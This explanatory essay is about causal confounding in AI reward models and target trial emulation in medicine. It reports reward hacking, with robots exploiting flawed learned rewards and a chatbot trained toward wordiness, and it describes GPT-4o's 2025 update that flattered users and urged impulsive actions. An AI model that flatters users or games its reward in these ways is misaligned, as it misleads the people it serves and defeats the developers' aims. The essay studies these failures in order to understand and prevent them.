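Overlap requires that every combination of prompt and responses could have appeared in the log. A log cannot meet this requirement literally, because most prompts occur only once. In practice, training a reward model requires data in which the features that matter occur in all their combinations. For example, the data should include both short and long accurate answers, and both correct and incorrect polite ones.

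### When the person who asks is also the judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate hidden confounding with the example of a medical expert, who asks more technical questions than a layperson would and also wants more technical answers. The user's expertise, which the log doesn't record, affects both the prompt and the judgment.

Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that half of a medical chatbot's users are clinicians. Clinicians use technical language in 90% of their questions and laypeople in 10%. Offered a technical answer and a plain one, clinicians pick the technical one 90% of the time and laypeople 20%, however they worded the question. In the log, clinicians wrote 90% of the technical questions, so

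P(technical answer wins | technical question) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

If somebody made all users word their questions technically, their tastes would stay the same, and

P(technical answer wins | do(technical question)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The wording of a question is evidence of who is asking, much as the alert in the invented clinic was evidence of illness. A reward model that uses the wording does well as long as the same people keep writing the same way. Then laypeople start pasting in sentences from their hospital letters, and 90% of their questions become technical too. The reward model still gives the technical answer an 83% chance of being preferred, so a chatbot trained on it keeps giving laypeople technical answers, even though four in five of them would have preferred plain ones.

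Choosing the two responses at random doesn't prevent this. It only ensures that the log accurately reflects which response was more popular among the people who wrote such prompts. Someone who treats the prompt as context, as Frauen and colleagues do, might therefore say that the estimate is right for the logged users but doesn't carry over to others. The chatbot makes the same mistake under either description. Comparing two answers to one prompt cancels anything that makes a user generous or harsh toward both, but it doesn't cancel a taste for technical answers, which favors one of the two.

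The severity of confounding depends on how the developer collects the data. A company that hires annotators can assign prompts at random, which would break the link between an annotator's aims and the prompt. On *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, users write their own prompts and then vote. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that prompts now cover topics that hired annotators may not know, although users have little incentive to vote carefully. The person who asked a question is often the best judge of the answer, but when the same person does both, the question and the judgment share causes.

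Feedback on single responses is even more exposed to confounding, because there is no second response to the same prompt to compare with. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that data on users' reactions stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They used a model that predicts a thumbs-up to help select training examples, but took their main reward from trained annotators' preferences.

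Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of confounding on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected for two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own type of prompt. They relabeled the data to control how often the judge's aim matched the type of prompt. They then trained three reward models: a basic model, a multihead model with a separate output for each aim, and an adversarial model whose training also discourages internal representations that reveal the aim.

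The hard test used cases where the judge's aim didn't match the prompt type, such as a judge who wants helpfulness comparing answers to a prompt from the harmlessness set. When aim and prompt type always matched in training, the basic, multihead and adversarial models all scored below 55% on these mismatched cases, where guessing would get 50%. When the confounding was weaker, the multihead and adversarial models were more accurate on them than the basic model.

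The overlap condition predicts this result. If nobody in the training data judged a harmlessness prompt for helpfulness, a model has to extrapolate how such a person would vote, and changing the architecture doesn't supply the missing evidence. Once the data include some of these cases, a model that separates helpfulness from harmlessness can make better use of them.

### Features that go together in the responses

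A reward model can go wrong even when all the judges want the same thing and the developer assigns the prompts at random. If truthful answers in the data usually also follow instructions, it is hard to tell from the votes which of the two qualities people were rewarding.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment shows the effect. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each answer separately for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They trained a reward model on data in which these two qualities had a correlation of 0.6. Accuracy was 67.8% on new examples from the same distribution and 59.7% on examples from outside it. The remedy here is to add more answers that have one quality and lack the other. Recording each user's profession, the remedy for the medical chatbot, would not help.

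Response length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that learned rewards rise with response length and that chatbots trained on them become wordy. Nie and colleagues filter response pairs by how much they differ in length or emoji count, to keep their preference model from relying on either.

Length and votes can be correlated for two reasons. Longer answers may win because they contain more of what the person wanted. The content then causes both the length and the vote, and a reward model that gives points for length itself is causally confused. But people may also skim both answers and vote for the one that looks more thorough, which *compar:IA* lists as a risk on its own site. In that case length does cause the vote, and the reward model has correctly learned how people vote, but their votes are a poor measure of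 what the developer wants. *compar:IA* warns that such stylistic bias is hard to separate from genuine preference.

Even a slight bias toward length can do a lot of damage, because training the chatbot exaggerates it. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every 100 extra words. Between two equally good answers that differ by 50 words, this raises the longer one's predicted chance of winning from 50% to only 56%, which barely affects accuracy on the test set. The chatbot, however, can write 1,000 extra words and gain five points. When training includes a penalty for straying from the original model π₀, the best policy is

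π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, five extra points make an answer e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to an equally good short one as it was before.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how poorly a reward model's test accuracy can predict the behavior of a robot trained on it. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to generate 52,326 preferences between recorded attempts. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then compared a robot trained on that model with one trained on the true reward.

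| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots did maximize the learned reward. In Reacher, the robot trained on the reward model folded its arm and spun very fast. The model gave it 45.0 points, compared with 3.4 for the robot that had learned from the true reward. The training data contained a slight correlation between speed and high reward, and the spinning robot extended it to speeds far beyond any in the data.

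The feeding robot failed for a different reason. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between their positions equals the absolute distance. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference when it should have favored a smaller absolute distance. The signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon past the patient than for feeding them.

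Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities greatly improved results on the Reacher task. It didn't help on the feeding task, because that reward model had learned the wrong relationship between a relevant input and the reward. A developer who knows exactly which features are relevant can still get a bad reward model if the data cover only one side of the patient's head.

In another test, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, though the preferences still depended on the food. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it learned from the true reward, so only the reward model needed to see the food. Of their tests, this one is closest to the situation where a judge knows something that the log omits.

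Noise in the preferences also did harm that didn't show up in validation accuracy. Robots trained with some reward models that were 99.5% accurate performed worse than robots trained with reward models that had less training data and were 98.5% accurate.

A formula generated all of these preferences, so the results show what correlated features, thin coverage and missing inputs can do even when judges don't differ. They don't establish how often these problems occur in chatbots. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added misleading features, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers, to either 10% or 90% of the examples used to train language models. Across 162 trained models, accuracy often fell at the higher share, but in some settings it held steady or improved.

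The training method also mattered. On several document question-answering tasks, models trained to reproduce good answers scored about 40–48%, while models trained on preferences scored about 30–34%. The preference methods did better in arithmetic.

### Taking the misleading features out

The simplest way to correct length bias is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a small Llama model, and at the heaviest penalty the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41% while the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had neither effect.

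A likely explanation is that hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages, and reward models already tend to favor answers that sound confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution because training has moved from exploiting one misleading feature to exploiting another.

When retested on five reward models, a published correction for length reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over all answers to a standard set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models penalized length after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Some prompts call for longer answers, so a correlation over all prompts mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt.

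Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. This is because a chatbot trained on the corrected reward produces different responses from those in the test set. Developers can distinguish these cases by measuring the trained chatbot's own responses, if they also track other features it might exploit, such as confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the necessary measurements.

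Some newer methods are designed to find the misleading features automatically. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called CausalRM. It splits the language model's internal summary of a prompt and response into two parts, called causal and non-causal, and computes the reward from the causal part only. Training limits how much information the causal part can hold, so that it keeps little beyond what predicts the votes. A second network predicts the votes from the non-causal part, and training shapes that part to make the prediction as hard as possible. A third network reconstructs the original summary from both parts, which keeps the split from discarding information.

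On average, CausalRM predicted preferences 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points more accurately than a standard reward model across mathematics and dialogue, on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The gains were larger in the models trained with these reward models. A model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of familiar mathematics problems and 89.6% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for a model trained with the standard reward model. The best rival method reached 72.5% and 88.5%.

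Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. On test data where the phrase was uninformative, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than with clean training data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. An earlier method that limits information but doesn't split it into two parts lost 4.0 points, so much of the protection probably comes from limiting information.

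This training cannot ensure that the "causal" part contains only causes of the votes. The causal part is whatever best predicts the logged votes within the limit, and the objective does not distinguish the reasons for a vote from features that reliably occur with those reasons. In the planted data, the phrase predicted the votes quite well. In the medical chatbot's log, technical wording helps to predict which answer wins, so it would probably end up in the causal part.

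In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate the text. They state the conditions under which a method can recover the right features, and they prove two results.

The first method requires a surrogate, a recorded stand-in for the misleading attribute, such as length. If the surrogate varies enough and affects all the spurious variables, a model can in principle recover the variables that are independent of it. But if thorough answers are usually longer, thoroughness isn't independent of length, and the method will treat thoroughness as spurious too.

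The second result requires several judges instead of a surrogate. Each judge scores responses by a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. If one judge uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the method keeps 3 and 4. This gives the right answer only if every judge cares about everything that matters and no spurious feature sways all of them. If all the judges were biased toward length, the method could not distinguish that bias from a real value. The medical chatbot has the opposite problem. Clinicians and laypeople legitimately want different things, so keeping only what they share would discard some of what each group wants.

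Ng and colleagues tested the version with a surrogate in two experiments. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." tended to accompany correct answers in training, and they varied how often it did so in testing. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. In the other, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. Their method's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the standard model, which did worse than random guessing when the pattern changed. These are large improvements, but a reward model with 60% accuracy is still weak, and in both experiments the researchers knew which feature to remove.

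None of these methods accounts for who chose to give feedback. Wang, Pan and colleagues study learning from clicks, copies and upvotes in a separate project also called *CausalRM*. They combine a loss that allows for mistaken feedback with propensity scoring, a standard technique in drug studies. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics gets the treatment. Researchers use it to make the groups they compare more alike, but it can balance only recorded characteristics.

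### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

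OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions. A model can evidently get worse in important ways while the feedback on it looks fine.

The episode is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs signal.

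OpenAI's account also doesn't show that the ratings were confounded, though they could have been. People seeking reassurance may both write prompts that invite agreement and give more thumbs-ups. A reward model would then attribute their approval to the agreement rather than to the kind of user. But OpenAI published no breakdown of who left ratings or on what sort of conversation. A simpler explanation is that people like it when a chatbot agrees with them. If so, the flattery did cause the thumbs-ups, and the error was to treat a thumbs-up as a measure of whether the answer was good for the user.

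The A/B test is slight evidence for the simpler explanation. Such tests normally assign users to the old or new model at random, so the two groups should contain similar shares of people looking for reassurance, and the new model was still well received. To test this directly, OpenAI could show randomly chosen users either an agreeable or a candid answer to the same prompt and compare the ratings. If the agreeable answers still got higher ratings, adjusting for the type of user would not remove the problem, and the company would need to measure a different outcome. After the episode, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

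## Target trial emulation: stating the experiment the data stand in for

Often nobody has run the experiment that would settle a question, such as randomly showing users agreeable or candid answers, and researchers have only the log. In target trial emulation, they write a protocol for that experiment, called the target trial, and then use the log to imitate it part by part. *Are Target Trial Emulations (TTEs) the “gold standard” for observational studies?* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2022) traces the idea, which predates the name, to 1953, when Dorn advised researchers to ask how they would run a study if they could do a controlled experiment.

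### The parts of the protocol

Fu's worked example uses data from the Swedish Renal Registry to compare two kinds of blood pressure drug, renin-angiotensin system inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, in people with advanced kidney disease.

The protocol starts with eligibility. The study included adults under a kidney specialist's care whose kidney function was below a set level, who had never had a transplant, and who had used neither drug in the previous 180 days. Researchers must be able to determine all of this when a person enters the study. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (Noma, 2026) lists the use of later information as a frequent mistake, and Fu warns against including only the people who went on to follow a particular treatment. The records also limit which criteria researchers can use. Insurance claims often show that a patient had a blood test but not the result,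 so a claims study can't require a potassium level below 5.0.

The treatment strategies have to be just as precise. In the kidney study, they were to start one drug or to start the other. "Start the drug and keep taking it" is a different strategy that needs more data, because researchers then have to track whatever leads people to stop. Some familiar questions, such as how body mass index (BMI) affects health, fail at this step because no trial can assign people a BMI. A trial could assign a diet, an operation or a drug, but these might affect health differently even if they lowered weight by the same amount, so an estimate of "the effect of BMI" mixes their effects.

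A trial would assign treatment at random. Researchers working from records instead put each patient in the group that the patient's data fit, then adjust for the reasons behind the choice of treatment, which here included age, kidney function, blood pressure, other illnesses and recent hospital stays. Imagining the trial helps them decide what to adjust for. A trial comparing kidneys from living donors with kidneys from deceased donors would randomize the recipients, so the recipients would be similar in both groups but the donors would not. Any lower quality of the deceased donors' kidneys is part of the treatment, so the analysis should adjust for the recipients' characteristics but not the donors'.

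Time zero is the moment when a person meets the eligibility criteria, is assigned a treatment strategy and enters follow-up. In a trial, all three happen at randomization. Researchers working from records have to choose the moment, and the kidney study used the day the patient filled the first prescription. Follow-up ended at the outcome, at the end of the data or after five years.

The outcomes were dialysis or transplant, death, and major cardiovascular events. These are fairly hard to miss, but whether other outcomes are found depends on who looks for them. In ordinary care, both patients and their doctors know what the patients are taking. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, cites a study in which people who started a statin were 46% more likely to get a dementia diagnosis than people who didn't. Vart suspects that the statin users were more alert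 to side effects and so more likely to see a doctor about their memory.

The protocol also has to state the causal contrast, which is the difference the study is meant to estimate. An intention-to-treat contrast compares people by the strategy they started with, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol contrast compares what would happen if everyone kept to their strategy, and this was the kidney study's target. Noma notes that the two contrasts measure different effects, so a gap between them isn't in itself a sign of bias. The last part of the protocol is the analysis plan, which researchers should settle before they see any results.

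### Immortal time

A mistake about time zero can make an ineffective drug appear to have a large benefit, even though time zero, like most of these parts, looks like a formality. Imagine 1,000 patients who all get a diagnosis on the same day. Each month, 10% of those still alive die. At the end of the first month, half of the survivors start a drug that does nothing. Two months after the diagnosis, a researcher sorts the patients by whether they ever took the drug.

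| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 450 | 550 |
| Deaths in month one | 0 | 100 |
| Deaths in month two | 45 | 45 |
| Dead by the end of month two | 10% | 26.4% |

The useless drug appears to prevent more than 60% of deaths. No user died in month one because any patient who died that month did so before becoming a user. Epidemiologists call such a stretch of follow-up immortal time, and the error it causes immortal time bias.

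The simplest fix, called a landmark analysis, is to start the clock at the end of month one, when the survivors either start the drug or don't. Each group then has 450 people, of whom 45 die in the following month, so the drug shows no benefit. As *Statistical Methods for Accommodating Immortal Time* (2022) points out, this analysis leaves out everyone who died before the new time zero, so its results apply only to people who survived the first month.

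Another approach starts follow-up at the first dose for users and at diagnosis for non-users. In this example, that would not bias a comparison of monthly death rates, since the risk is the same every month. But if the illness is most dangerous just after diagnosis, follow-up includes the worst weeks only for non-users.

Eligibility criteria can also introduce immortal time. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared replacing one knee with replacing both in stages, and included only people who supplied data 12 months after surgery. If the operation affects who responds, and persistent pain affects both response and outcome, the comparison is biased.

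Immortal time can bias real studies as much as it did the invented one. Hansford and colleagues report that Kuehne and colleagues estimated the effect of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which events happen in two groups, so 1 means no difference and a ratio below 1 favors the treatment. The design with immortal time gave 0.56, while the design that imitated a trial gave 1.12, which was compatible with the actual trial's result.

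Fu describes a similar case from kidney medicine. The randomized IDEAL trial compared early with late dialysis and found a hazard ratio of 1.04. Fu's emulation gave 0.96, while two common but flawed designs gave 1.46 and 1.58, which made early dialysis look dangerous. Such mistakes are common. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

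### Cloning, censoring and weighting

A doctor who has just made the diagnosis can't use a landmark analysis to decide whether to plan on the drug. That decision requires comparing two strategies from the day of diagnosis: starting the drug after a month if the patient is still alive, or never starting it. On that day no patient has completed either strategy, so the records can't show which group each patient belongs in. Hansford and colleagues give the example of comparing lung cancer surgery within six months of diagnosis with no surgery. The standard method for such questions has three steps.

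1. Clone. Copy each patient's record into every strategy that it fits at time zero.
2. Censor. Stop following a copy as soon as the patient does something that its strategy rules out.
3. Weight. Count the remaining copies more heavily, so that they also stand in for similar patients whose copies dropped out.

In the example, each group begins with 1,000 copies, of which 100 die in month one. An early death now counts in both groups, because the patient had not yet departed from either strategy. At the end of the month, the researcher censors the 450 copies in the "start" group whose patients didn't start, and counts the other 450 double. Of the 450 that remain, 45 die in month two and count as 90, so the two-month risk is 190 in 1,000, or 19%. The same steps give 19% for the "never start" group. Both results are correct for a drug with no effect, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

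The weights do more work when health affects who starts. Suppose half of the 900 survivors are frail, with a 15% risk of dying in month two, and the rest are robust, with a 5% risk. Doctors start the drug in 20% of the frail and 80% of the robust. Even with the right time zero, 7% of starters and 13% of non-starters die in month two. The remedy is to give each patient the weight

w = 1 / P(kept to the strategy | health)

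so a frail starter counts five times and a robust starter 1.25 times. The risk in month two is then 10% in both groups. But if the records omit frailty, nobody can compute these weights, and the false benefit remains.

When patients can depart from a strategy at many points, the weights multiply:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₜ

Someone who kept to the strategy for a year, with a 50% chance of doing so each month, would stand in for 4,096 people. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem when it reweights long logs. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026) borrows a remedy from that field. It estimates how common each patient state would be if everyone followed the strategy, relative to how common it is among the people who did, and uses this ratio instead of multiplying the monthly weights. This still requires a model of how patients' states change over time, and the current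 state has to contain everything that matters from the past.

Cloning can also produce biased estimates when the records are coarse. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) uses simulations to show that this may happen if treatment comes before the outcome within a single time interval, as when a patient starts a drug and dies in the same month. It proposes a modified version of the method to correct the bias.

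### How often emulations match trials

The obvious way to test the method is to emulate trials whose results are available. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the largest such effort, RCT-DUPLICATE. The team used three US insurance databases to emulate 30 completed trials and two that were still running. They registered every protocol before the analysis and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. They picked trials that looked feasible to emulate, so the results show what the method can do in good conditions.

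The correlation between the tr ​ials' and emulations' estimates was 0.82. In 66% of pairs, the emulation's estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. The trial and emulation agreed on statistical significance in 75% of pairs, but this includes 19% that only partly agreed, in which the emulation met the trial's standard for "no worse than the comparison drug" but may also have suggested that the drug was better.

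Agreement depended heavily on whether the databases could support the trial's design. The team split the trials into 16 they had emulated closely and 16 they hadn't.

| | Close emulations | Other emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trials | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on significance, full or partial | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's interval | 88% | 50% |

Some of the mismatches can be explained by differences between the trials and their emulations. Some trials required patients to stop their usual medicine on entry, which seldom happens in routine care. In one of these, the IMPACT trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the ratio was 0.85 in the trial and 1.13 in the emulation, on opposite sides of 1 (no effect). In other trials, treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record drugs, so the emulations could include only people who lived to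 be discharged.

The 0.93 is encouraging, but Wang and Schneeweiss devised the split after the fact, and removing one or two outlying pairs moved the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), collected 106 pairs from 49 studies and found lower correlations of 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. In 79% of pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance could explain, but this test is lenient because a small study with a wide margin of error passes it easily.

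Most researchers who emulate a trial also already know its result, and journals may prefer emulations that match. There is little evidence from emulations done before the trial's result was known, and it is mixed. RCT-DUPLICATE included two trials that had not yet finished, and it predicted both results well. But an emulation about invasive treatment for older people with heart attacks did not agree with the later trial.

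That last case comes from *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which the emulation clearly failed. Fan and colleagues used UK primary care records linked to hospital and death data, and started a new emulated trial each month for five years. They compared people with heart failure who began a drug with those who didn't. Randomized trials had shown that beta-blockers greatly reduced deaths, and the one major trial of digoxin had shown no effect on deaths. Fan and colleagues tried four ways of adjusting for confounding. The table gives the relative risk or rate of death over two years.

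| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Propensity score matching | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Deep learning | 1.16 | 1.44 |

Targeted maximum likelihood models both the treatment and the outcome, and gives a consistent estimate if either model is right. The deep learning method used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to process each patient's whole record up to time zero. None of the four methods found the benefit of beta-blockers, and all of them made digoxin appear to increase mortality.

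A simulation by Fan and colleagues helps to explain why. They kept the real patients but simulated the treatments and deaths, setting the true ratio at 0.61. When the methods had all the confounders, their estimates ranged from 0.61 to 0.66. When the researchers withheld two confounders, the estimate rose to 0.78 with inverse probability weighting and to 0.75 with targeted maximum likelihood. The deep learning estimate stayed at 0.64, because the model could still use traces of the missing conditions elsewhere in the record.

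A network that uses the whole record can make up for a researcher's careless list of variables, but only if the record contains the missing information. In the real data, a standard grade of heart failure severity was missing for more than 95% of patients. The network predicted who would get the drugs better than the simpler models did, but this separated users from non-users more sharply, which left less overlap between the groups, and it didn't bring the estimates closer to the trials. Fan and colleagues caution that they compared each drug with usual care, and that comparing two drugs might have worked better.

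### The critics

Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024), in *“Target Trial Emulation” for Observational Studies*, think the framework is useful but "not a panacea". They discuss a study of US veterans that compared two Covid-19 vaccines. The study set time zero at the first dose and matched people on age, sex, race and whether they lived in a city. The result would still be biased if people in different occupations tended to get different vaccines and also had different risks of infection. They want researchers to specify the analysis in advance and report how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

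Pearce and Vandenbroucke object more strongly. They accept that the veterans' study is probably sound, because which vaccine a person got was largely a matter of chance. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people is much harder, since the two groups live and seek care differently. Pearce and Vandenbroucke doubt that any adjustment can remove the effect of these differences. Their best evidence is a study by Danaei and colleagues that emulated trials of two kinds of drug. It found that statins lowered mortality, as trials had shown, but that blood pressure drugs raised it, which contradicts many trials.

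For such questions they would rather change the design, for example by comparing people who test positive for a disease with people who test negative, so that everyone in the study is someone who gets tested. They fear that students who learn to treat the emulated trial as the ideal will stop looking for designs like this.

Vart objects partly to the word "emulation", which suggests that a study has come close to matching a trial, and proposes "approximation", which at worst undersells the result. The underlying worry is about records. Whether an older person gets a statin depends on frailty, memory and what the patient wants from treatment, and databases rarely hold any of these. Even simple facts can be unreliable. In one New York hospital's records, 36.4% of smoking entries were "unknown", and 54.5% of patients had impossible changes, such as from current smoker to never having smoked.

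The usual reply is that design errors and confounding are separate problems, and that emulation was meant to solve only the first. Fu says this outright, as do Hansford and colleagues, and Vart grants that the framework has corrected serious design flaws. The same division appears in the example of the invented patients. Moving time zero removed the gap between 10% and 26.4%, but when doctors favored robust patients, a gap between 7% and 13% remained until the researcher used data on frailty.

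This reply seems right, though it is a large concession. The dialysis studies show that design errors alone can produce a large false effect, and the heart failure study shows that confounding can still produce one after those errors are removed. A careful protocol is therefore worth having, but it is poor evidence that the answer is correct. More computing power does not change this. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, write that "AI cannot repair a flawed design", and they rate even RCT-DUPLICATE as supportive evidence, to be read alongside the trials.

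### A protocol for demonstrations and one for preferences

The same eight parts can describe an experiment that a machine learning log stands in for. The two protocols below are proposals. The first is for demonstrations in which people steer a robot arm to carry a full cup to a saucer, and some of them stop on the way to adjust the grip. The second is for a chatbot's log of answers that users could rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

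| Part | Demonstration set: does adjusting the grip help? | Preference log: does padding win approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Every attempt in which the cup left the table, including the failures | Every answer that appeared on a user's screen, rated or not |
| Strategies | Stop after five seconds to adjust the grip, or carry straight on | Give the same content in 100 words or in 200 |
| Assignment | The operator chose, so adjust for the operator, the first grip and how full the cup was | The chatbot chose, so adjust for the prompt, the model version and the kind of user |
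| Time zero | The cup leaves the table | The answer appears |
| Follow-up | Until the cup lands, falls or has been in the air for 30 seconds | Until the user rates the answer or ends the session |
| Outcome | The cup reaches the saucer without a spill | Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or no rating |
| Causal contrast | Every operator adjusts the grip, against none does (per-protocol) | Every user gets the padded answer, against every user gets the short one (intention-to-treat) |
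| Analysis | Clone each attempt, censor it when the operator departs from the strategy, and weight the rest | Weight by the chance of each length given the prompt and user, and by the chance of a rating |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, so the outcome in the first protocol is whether the cup arrives. A trial of what the operator reacted to would instead use the operator's action as its outcome.

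Writing out the protocol exposes the same immortal-time problem in the cup data as in the drug example. Suppose that 10% of the cups still held are dropped in each five-second stretch, and that half of the operators still holding a cup after the first stretch stop to adjust their grip. After ten seconds, 10% of the attempts with an adjustment have failed, compared with 26.4% of those without, even if the adjustment does nothing, because every cup dropped in the first stretch counts as an attempt without one. A developer who trained only on the attempts with an adjustment, because they seem more successful, would get a robot that stops to adjust its grip without any benefit.

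In the preference log, the eligibility row matters most. Developers usually train on the answers that got ratings, but users decide whether to rate an answer after they have seen it. Suppose 100 users see a short answer, another 100 see a padded one, and 60 in each group like what they see. Half of the users who see the short answer rate it, which gives 30 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Half of those who like the padded answer also rate it, but only 10% of those who dislike it do, because most of them give up before the end. The padded answer therefore gets 30 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down. Its approval rate is 88% and the short answer's is 60%, although users like them equally. The knee study has the same flaw because it included only the patients who replied after 12 months.

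The row on strategies explains some of the difficulty with length bias. "Longer" is as vague an intervention as "a lower BMI", because a chatbot can lengthen an answer by adding facts, hedges or filler. A developer who specifies a trial that varies only the filler can see that they need logged answers with the same content at different lengths, and may find very few.

### Keeping only the successes

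Before cloning, engineers sometimes discard failed demonstrations so that the robot won't imitate them. But success is determined after the operator decides how to act, so this filter is an eligibility rule that uses later information. Among operators who ran with a full cup, it keeps only the one who happened not to spill.

Some methods build this selection into the policy. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the action from the current state and the total reward, or return, that followed in the log. The developer then asks for a high return, and the policy produces the actions that usually came before one. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer. The approach works when the same actions always have the same results, because repeating a successful sequence will succeed again. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that it can fail badly when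 chance affects the results.

Their simplest example has three actions, which the log contains in equal numbers. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the records with a return of exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took that gamble and won. A policy that imitates these records will gamble a third of the time, and its average return is

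⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

The developer asked for 1 and could have gotten it every time. More data doesn't help, because the filter removes the losing gambles no matter how many there are.

Paster and colleagues prove exactly when such a policy can be relied on to reach its goal z. For the states s and actions a in the log, the condition is

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

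Selecting the records that reached the goal must not change how the world appears to respond to actions. The gamble breaks this condition because it always wins in the selected records.

The proposed remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that a record's group can be used to infer what the policy did but does not help predict how chance events turned out. It then labels every record with its group's average return and trains the policy on those averages. A winning gamble and a losing gamble land in the same group and get the same poor score. This is close to an intention-to-treat analysis, which also scores a strategy by the average result of everyone who started it.

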